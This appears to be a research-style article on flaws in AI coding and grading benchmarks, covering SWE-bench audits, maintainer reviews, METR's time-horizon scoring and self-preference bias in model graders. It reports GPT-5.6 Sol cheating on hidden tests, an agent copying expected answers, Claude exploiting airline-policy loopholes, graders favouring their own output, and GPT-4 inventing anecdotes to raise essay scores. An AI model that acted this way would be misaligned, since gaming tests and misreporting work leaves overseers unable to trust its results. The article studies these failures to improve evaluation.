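| The tests cover features the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug, and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

In the first example, an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it gave its function a different name from the one used in the tests. If the agent could see the tests, it might change correct code to satisfy them.

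The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 kept failing them. Unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing, so the rate can't be extended to all of SWE-bench Verified. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed, and the other 362 weren't checked. The selection also tends to miss problems whose tests are too easy, because o3 would probably have passed those every time and the engineers would never have reviewed them.

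If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Unfair tests like this one favor models that have seen the answer. The issues and their fixes are public, and all three models that OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce some of them from memory.

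OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

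For the July audit, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and it flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first, Codex agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, which classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

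Both percentages count the other 445 tasks as sound, though nobody reviewed them closely. If the filter missed any broken tasks, the true share is higher. But the engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have inclined them to find fault. OpenAI tried to limit this bias by having them form their own view before reading the automated analysis.

Models can pass some broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these probably have tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review by agents found it in only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it suggests that the agents were less likely to notice overly lenient tests.

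OpenAI sells models that score lower when tests are unfair, so it has a reason to look hard for unfair tests. But its findings are more credible because they required it to withdraw its support for one benchmark it had curated and another it had recommended five months earlier.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Someone has to read the code that passed the tests to find out whether any of it is bad. In March, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. The tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

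The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of these.

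Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. METR thinks personal judgement about finishing touches explains part of this, because the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. To adjust for these rejections, METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

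After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with about 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good AI work as good human work. If they recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the AI scores should be somewhat higher.

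Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes often failed to fix the problem even when they passed the tests, while later Claude models' changes were rejected more for code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models. A test can show that a function returns the right number, but it doesn't normally show whether the next programmer will understand the code. The tests are therefore an incomplete rubric, even though the test program applies them without error.

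METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a finer breakdown from a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
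| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four changes passed, so the 25% is a single change. But faults outside the main function were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. METR estimated that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of human work, on tasks that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent that does most of the work is useful, but a benchmark overstates its usefulness by counting the task as done. For the March study, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study.

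The agents in both studies had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a pull request after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might fix many of the formatting and documentation problems, and newer models may do better even without them. Anthropic suggests supplementing the tests with a model that grades code quality against a rubric, which would cover some of what maintainers object to.

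METR also looked for correct work that the tests had rejected. Among the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, maintainers found only one issue where the tests had failed an acceptable change. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% because the two reviews measured different things. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether these particular changes were good, and a change can be bad even if the tests are unfair. A sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out a rate of 15% across the benchmark.

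### A loophole in an airline's policy

The flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark Sierra created. An agent serves simulated airline customers and has to follow a written policy that bars customers from modifying basic economy bookings. Under the rubric, the agent should refuse to make such a change.

Anthropic describes two ways around the policy in the model's system card, a report on its tests. In some runs, Claude cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. The policy allows cabin upgrades, and it allows flight changes in higher cabins, so in other runs Claude upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. Sometimes it moved the customer back to basic economy afterwards.

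Anthropic has described this behavior in different ways. Its engineering guide calls it a better solution for the user. The launch announcement, as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". According to the system card, Claude acted against the apparent intent of the policy and followed the letter of its instructions but not their spirit.

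In a test written by Sierra, a simulated airline customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family. Sierra expected the agent to refuse, but Claude found a way to do it. The passenger would call that a success, but the agent works for the airline, which would have to honor the new booking. Anthropic is a poor judge because it wants its model to look good. Sierra doesn't run an airline, so it loses nothing whether the agent refuses or not.

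A real airline should decide, because it knows what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to make people pay for flexibility, the upgrade achieves that and the airline has made a sale. But if Claude then downgrades the booking and the customer gets the difference back, the rule has failed. If the airline wants no changes to cheap tickets, both of Claude's methods fail.

But the airline would have to make that decision before the agent starts work. Failing an agent for breaking an unstated rule would be unfair, and Anthropic's guide likewise says that any task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Claude stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every route to a modification, so the policy's wording was a large part of the problem.

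Anthropic also corrected this and other faults in the airline section. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections widened the gap between the two models from almost nothing to about ten points. The loopholes account for an unknown share of that gap. Outsiders should check corrections that a company makes to a test of its own product, and Anthropic has submitted its corrections to the benchmark's authors.

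### Does a cheating run count as a failure?

METR uses a suite of software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent worked for ten hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

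Anthropic's guide mentions several tasks in METR's time-horizon suite that also had unfair criteria. They asked the agent to reach a certain score but gave credit only for exceeding it, so models that stopped at the stated score failed and models that ignored the instruction did better.

In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model raises its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

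| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not published |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

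The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last method puts the model above 50% on tasks of this length, and so gives it a time horizon longer than these tasks.

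Each treatment has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR detecting the cheating, since an undetected case counts as a success.

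METR said none of the three was a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

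Claude's rebooking and GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits both got around what the test's author intended. But Claude gave the customer a real booking through steps that the policy's wording arguably allowed, while GPT-5.6 Sol got information about the answers without solving the task. A definition like METR's, which depends on what the task forbids, therefore works better when the task's author has written down the limits. In August, METR (2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

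### Testing a check with a known defect

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI checks its graders for office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Scale sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in presenting its method favorably, but the article's most striking result is that checks Scale itself had generated failed.

Scale starts with a rubric written by people. It replaces each criterion that a small program can judge accurately with that program, and a model grades the rest. Scale does this partly for consistency. When grading three identical copies of the same work, its model grader returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the programs gave all three the same score. The programs also agreed with the model on 99.5% of the criteria that the model had marked as met. That figure excludes the criteria the model had marked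 as not met, so we can't tell from it whether the programs are too lenient.

Scale tests each new check on an artifact with a deliberate defect before using it. The shop owner could do the same with her price report by making one price in a good report wrong and grading it again. If the score stays the same, her rubric doesn't check whether prices are correct.

Shi and colleagues tried this on 38 tasks for which coding models had written 603 checks. All 603 gave full marks to the known-good reference answers. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in each deliverable, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 graders failed its corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, at least one check caught the error, but the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because the other criteria outweighed it.

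Those 13 cases need a different scoring rule, since the checks themselves worked. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate for central facts such as the headline number, meaning that the whole deliverable fails if it doesn't meet that criterion. This gate resembles the strict criteria in *RUBAS*.

A hard gate also makes grading mistakes more serious. If a check wrongly rejects a rounded number, the document loses a few points under a weighted average but fails entirely under a gate. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. In one task, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes a single yes-or-no comparison at the end, and a leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues therefore keep separate scores for the less important criteria.

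Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. Every SWE-bench problem already has one, the original human fix, yet the benchmark still included the `get_annotation` problem. An evaluator also needs a second correct solution, written differently, to find tests that are too narrow, and a wrong solution to find tests that are too lenient.

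The same method works on a model grader. Scale gave its grader a reference memo that should have scored close to 1, but the memo got only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for grading had dropped the charts, and the grader had marked the criteria about charts as met even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. After Scale added a model that could read images, the memo scored 0.98. The grader also caught a real error in another model's work, a chart bar that mixed up a gain and a loss.

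Planting a defect tests a grader only on that kind of defect. A grader that catches a wrong number may still miss a confusing explanation. The method also doesn't detect an agent that gets a correct result dishonestly. In one of Scale's tasks, an agent opened the file with the expected answers and copied them into two financial reports. The output was correct, so Scale needed the record of the agent's steps to identify the cheating. Shi and colleagues don't say how many of the 38 corrupted documents their graders would fail after the recommended changes.

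## Graders that favour their own output: the self-preference experiments

Scale AI's planted defects test whether a grader catches a particular error, but not whether it is more lenient with errors in its own work. That matters for a service like Outcomes, where one model both writes and grades. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026, later revised) is the first systematic study of this problem in grading by rubric.

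Pombal and colleagues found that graders still favoured their own output when they used a rubric, even though judging a criterion such as whether a text contains a comma leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two texts. The bias was much weaker with rubrics than when graders chose between two answers, but about as strong as when they gave one overall mark.

### Measuring the bias

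Pombal and colleagues began with two benchmarks where a program can determine the correct verdict, so that they could identify false passes. IFEval consists of 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas". They also took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and turned each of the 5,685 tests into a criterion. The grader had to judge from the code whether it would pass the test. Twelve models from five families (Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude) wrote answers and graded all the models' answers, including their own.

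A high false-pass rate on a grader's own work doesn't prove self-preference, because the grader may be lenient with everybody. The researchers therefore calculate a ratio:

ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own output / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' output

Both rates count only criteria that the work actually failed. The researchers exclude other models in the grader's family from the second rate, because a grader may favour those models' output too.

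Suppose a grader's own reports fail 100 criteria and the grader wrongly passes 6 of them, or 6%. If it wrongly passes 3% of the criteria that unrelated models' reports fail, the ratio is 6 / 3 = 2. A grader that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria regardless of which model wrote the report has a ratio of 1, so it shows no self-preference, though it is far less reliable.

The table gives the ratios for four of the twelve graders, with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no self-preference.

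| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |

GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, even though it was the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and it wrongly marked 128 of those failures, or 38%, as passes. On unrelated models' programs, its average rate was only 1.88%, and dividing by such a small rate gives a large ratio. The 128 false passes would raise GPT-5's own score by about 2.3 percentage points, while its false passes on other programs would raise an unrelated model's score by about 0.4 points on average.

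An advantage of under two points matters only in a close ranking. But in a loop like the one in Outcomes, the 38% matters more than the overall accuracy, because the grader is there to catch failures and send them back.

A grader with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 141 of the 143 criteria that its own answers had failed. Its ratio was still only 1.03, because it passed about 96% of other models' failures too.

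The evidence for self-preference is uneven. Eight of the twelve graders had a ratio clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, but only two did on IFEval. On HealthBench, six were clearly above 1 and four, including both Llama models, were clearly below. A model's result can also depend on its settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on IFEval at its default setting, but when the researchers set its reasoning effort explicitly, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose to about 1.6.

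### HealthBench scores

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and no program can check whether a response meets them. Pombal and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, as the reference. This probably hides some self-preference, because each grader is either one of the voters or from the same family as one. When the researchers removed the GPT family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

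They also calculated how far each grader raised or lowered each model's total score, after subtracting the grader's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points out of 100, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5. Sonnet's extra points and its ratio of 0.93 can both hold because the ratio counts only false passes and treats all criteria alike, while the total score also depends on the criteria's weights and on good work that the grader wrongly failed.

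Pombal and colleagues warn that a bonus like the one GPT-5 gave itself could decide a ranking of leading models. It wouldn't have changed first place in this group, because GPT-5 led by about eight points on the reference marks. GPT-5 also gave Sonnet two extra points, so its net bonus over Sonnet was about 2.6 points.

Self-preference varied by criterion. It was slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault, and stronger still on several medical themes. On criteria about emergency referrals, it was about twice as strong as on criteria with no theme, measured by the odds of an overly favourable mark. For communication the estimate was 6.5 times, but the interval ran from about 1 to 38, so the estimate is very imprecise. These themes leave room for interpretation. For example, if a rubric requires an answer to send a feverish baby to a doctor the same day, a grader might accept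 "see a doctor soon" from itself and reject it from another model.

### Hard items or own items?

A grader may pass its own bad work because the work is hard to judge, rather than because it favours its own output. GPT-5 was the best of the twelve models at programming, so it failed mostly on difficult problems, and its bugs were probably subtle. Weaker models also failed easy problems, where any grader can spot the mistake. The ratio could therefore be far above 1 even if GPT-5 judged its own programs no differently from the others.

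In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues proposed a baseline to separate these explanations in graders that choose between two answers (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*). They took questions that the grader had answered wrongly and a rival model had answered correctly, and recorded the probability that the grader voted for its own wrong answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the grader voted for the replacement. The difference between the two probabilities is their measure of self-preference.

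On multiple-choice exam questions, for example, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 42%. Only the difference of 23.3 points counts as self-preference, whereas earlier methods would have counted the full 65.4%. On maths problems, the same model slightly preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

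Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments the bias was zero or negative, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The models varied widely around the average. On maths, Qwen 2.5 72B kept 20 of its original 54 points (from only 20 questions), while most of the others kept almost none or reversed direction. Many of the graders were small or old by 2026 standards, such as GPT-3.5, and none applied a rubric. The objection still applies to rubrics, because Pombal and colleagues' basic ratio compares failures on different items.

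Their revised paper includes a check close to the proposed baseline. Using only the 209 LiveCodeBench tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs had failed, they found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 5.45 times as often as Sonnet's (interval 3.07 to 12.80). With Qwen 3 235B in Sonnet's place, the figure was 12.33. So the difficulty of GPT-5's mistakes explains a good part of the 20.15, but a substantial preference remains. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle. On HealthBench, restricting the comparison with Sonnet to criteria both models had failed lowered GPT-5's ratio only from 1.52 to 1.46.

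### One answer, eight graders

Another way to deal with difficulty is to compare how different graders score the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order, without the models' names.

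The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the grader that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven graders. If the grader that wrote an answer ranks it third and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places (interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

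Simpler measures would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other graders also ranked it best, so its bias was only 0.97. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a strict grader lowers its competitors' scores more than its own.

The disagreement doesn't prove that the author was wrong. The physicians in Ansari and colleagues' study had not finished their review, so the only standard is the seven outside models, which may share mistakes. A model may also apply the same standard of quality when it writes and when it grades. If that standard favours opening with the dosage, the model will write answers that do so and rank them highly, without recognising them as its own. The result is still unfair to a competitor that put the dosage at the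 end for good reason.

To find out whether the five criteria caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues removed them for 100 questions and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. They conclude that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference, but their experiment is too narrow to establish that. The criteria they removed were broad headings, and the ranking didn't have to be based on them even when they were included. They didn't test whether a more precise criterion, such as one requiring a particular dose, leaves less room for bias than a vague one.

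### Hiding the author's name

Labelling answers with their models' names slightly reduced graders' bias towards their own work. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer this way for 200 questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15, so more than nine-tenths of it remained. The result gives evaluators no reason to expect that hiding the names would remove the bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reached almost the opposite result using text that the models had not written. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections on four scales from 1 to 7. A model could not recognise its own phrasing, but its choices followed a pattern clear enough for a simple program to identify which model had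 made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other grader also rated them highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, or 0.18 with the two graders they had excluded for giving almost everything the same scores. A different analysis that kept all ten also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between graders, so some may still favour their own selections.

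The researchers then chose pairs of selections that a grader had scored about equally, and labelled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten graders both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but lowered the score for feasibility, so graders don't simply favour whatever carries that label.

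The two studies used different labels, which may explain why the effects differ. Chae and colleagues told the grader that it was the author. Ansari and colleagues used the names of eight models, and a model may not be able to identify its own name.

Their blind results differ too, most likely because a medical answer contains the model's style, formatting and reasoning, while a list of ready-made sentences doesn't. Pombal and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked nine graders whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the graders' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is only a correlation, because the features that make a program recognisable may also be the ones a grader likes. Hiding authorship is still worthwhile, since it takes very little effort and prevents a false or biasing label, but it doesn't stop a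 grader from favouring the style.

### Panels of graders

A model that favours its own work has less influence if it is one voter among several. Pombal and colleagues tested the majority vote of five graders, one from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, where self-preference was already weaker, none of the individual changes was statistically clear.

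The remaining 4.18 may not be mainly self-preference, because four of the five voters did not write GPT-5's programs. GPT-5's mistakes were probably harder for all five to spot. The panel's ratio for Gemma 3 27B's programs was 0.41, far below 1, presumably because that model's mistakes were easier to spot.

A vote also can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, where any grader's verdict of "pass" is an error. The graders agreed with each other more than chance would predict, so they were making some of the same errors.

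Ansari and colleagues recommend using graders from several families and reporting each grader's results separately. Pombal and colleagues think the accuracy of a panel's members matters more than the number of families they come from. But their analysis predicts the self-preference of individual members, not of the panel's vote, so it can't settle how to put a panel together. Pombal and colleagues also found that removing criteria on which graders often disagree reduces self-preference. This is risky for users, since a removed criterion may be important. It would be safer to have a person check those criteria.

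### What a fresh context window can remove

Outcomes starts each grader in a new context, and two papers give some reason to expect this to help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from an outside source. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge the same work more favourably in the conversation that produced it than in a new one, and that just telling them who wrote it has little effect.

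However, the gain may be small. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed having a model review its own work in a fresh session containing only the artifact, and tested this on 30 artifacts with 150 known errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the data and compared the methods by F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Both scores are low, so even the fresh session missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both. A second review in the original session didn't help either.

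A new context removes the agent's earlier reasoning and its claims to have checked something, except what it put in the artifact. The work also no longer appears as the grader's own previous turn. But the model has the same knowledge, habits and preferences in every context. Ansari and colleagues' graders were given only a question and eight anonymous answers, and they still favoured their own answers.

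If the shop owner's agent misses a delivery charge that one of the shops adds at checkout, its report will leave the charge out. A grader that uses the same model with a clean context will probably miss the charge too, unless a criterion requires it to go through the checkout. A grader from another model family might catch the charge, though it could also miss it.

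## Revising a draft against a grader: the essay-editing experiment and later tests

Reward hacking can arise while a model revises a single piece of work, without any training. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a grader's scores with human ratings over several revisions. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about current models.

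### Five revisions of a college essay

The researchers started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One model played two roles, with separate instructions for each. As grader, it scored the essay and suggested improvements, and as author, it rewrote the essay. It repeated this cycle five times, so each run yielded five new versions in addition to the original.

The rubric had four criteria: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The grader gave each a mark out of 10, plus an overall score. It always had to suggest improvements, even for a good essay, so its feedback never gave the author a reason to stop revising.

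The researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to rate the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators rated each essay. No annotator saw two versions from the same run, so none could give an essay credit for being a later draft.

With GPT-3.5, the grader and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The grader's scores then rose and levelled off, while the annotators' scores stalled, then fell at the last revision.

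The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The grader was still too generous, but the human scores also rose in the later revisions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a grader that always adds the same number of points still ranks drafts correctly. Such inflation wouldn't lead an author to prefer a worse draft, though it could lift a weak essay above a pass mark.

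GPT-3.5's scores and the annotators' scores strongly agreed only on conventions, where both kept improving. On the other three criteria, which leave more room for interpretation, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first revision, or saw the essays get worse in the last few revisions.

### What the author and grader had seen

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier conversation each role could see. The author and the grader each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 runs per model.

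| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the grader saw | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The amount of history can't explain this on its own. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, they had more information between them than when both saw one, yet the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the grader to misread the rubric in the same way. They didn't try two different models, which would have helped to test this. Each combination had only 23 runs, so a gap that isn't statistically significant may still exist.

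As a control, the researchers had another copy of the grader score each essay with the same rubric but without seeing the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could judge these essays roughly as people did. Something about taking part in the revisions made it too generous.

This is encouraging for Anthropic's Outcomes, where the agent remembers earlier rounds but each new grader doesn't. However, the author never saw the control grader's comments or tried to satisfy them, and every grader that did guide the author had seen at least one earlier round. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a grader with no memory stays accurate when an author revises to satisfy it.

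### Invented anecdotes

In one of two runs that Pan and colleagues published in full, GPT-4 revised an essay of general advice about happiness. The grader asked for personal anecdotes, so GPT-4 added one about a difficult semester at college, along with a quotation from Seneca. The grader raised the mark for depth from 7 to 9 and asked for more anecdotes. The next version introduced a best friend called Lisa, a cheerful lawyer, and got full marks on every criterion.

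The original essay didn't mention the semester or Lisa, so the model apparently made them up. A student who submitted this essay could get into serious trouble. The rubric's description of the best style mentions "honest" writing, but no criterion covers whether the events happened.

The annotators couldn't tell which stories were invented either, because they saw each version alone. Some of the rise in GPT-4's human scores may therefore have come from these stories. The student who wrote the original would have spotted them at once. Reviewers who judge only the finished work need a way to check its facts, just as the shop owner needs the source of each price.

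In the other run, GPT-3.5 revised an essay about leading a school's choral speaking team. After repeated requests from the grader for more reflection, it added general sentences about trust, empathy and leadership to the end. It also cut the original's closing joke. Under the rubric, reflection limited to "superficial generalizations" deserves 4 to 6, but the grader gave the essay 9 for depth.

The marks were also unstable. At one point the author returned the essay with no visible changes, and the grader lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7. An agent that responded to this drop would try to fix a problem that its last draft hadn't introduced.

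### Rubrics with a planted loophole

The essay rubric was reasonable, but the grader applied it badly. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) tested what models do when the rubric itself is faulty. He took rubrics for creative writing, such as film reviews, and added code that looked like part of an internal scoring program. Under this code, any text containing a particular irrelevant word would get the maximum score. On average, models included the word in 59% of trials.

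Gallego then tried a repair in four steps:

1. The model writes a response using the faulty rubric.
2. It critiques the response, still using that rubric.
3. It rewrites the rubric, with the response and critique in view.
4. It writes a new response using the new rubric.

After this, the word appeared in 3.2% of responses. For comparison, Gallego simply told the models not to game the rubric, which reduced the average to about 42%.

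| Model | Faulty rubric | With a warning | After rewriting the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The writing didn't get worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the responses against the rubrics without the loophole, and the average score rose for four of the models and stayed the same for Mistral Small. Some of that gain may come from the models having a second attempt, and no humans rated the texts.

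It is debatable whether the models were gaming the rubric. The instruction was part of the rubric, so a model that obeyed it was following the rubric, and a client might want a certain word in every review, such as the name of a product. But the code offered points for a word that had nothing to do with the task, and a careful writer would at least have wondered whether the client meant it. The experiment shows that models often follow an odd instruction when offered a high score for doing so, but not that they knew the user would object.

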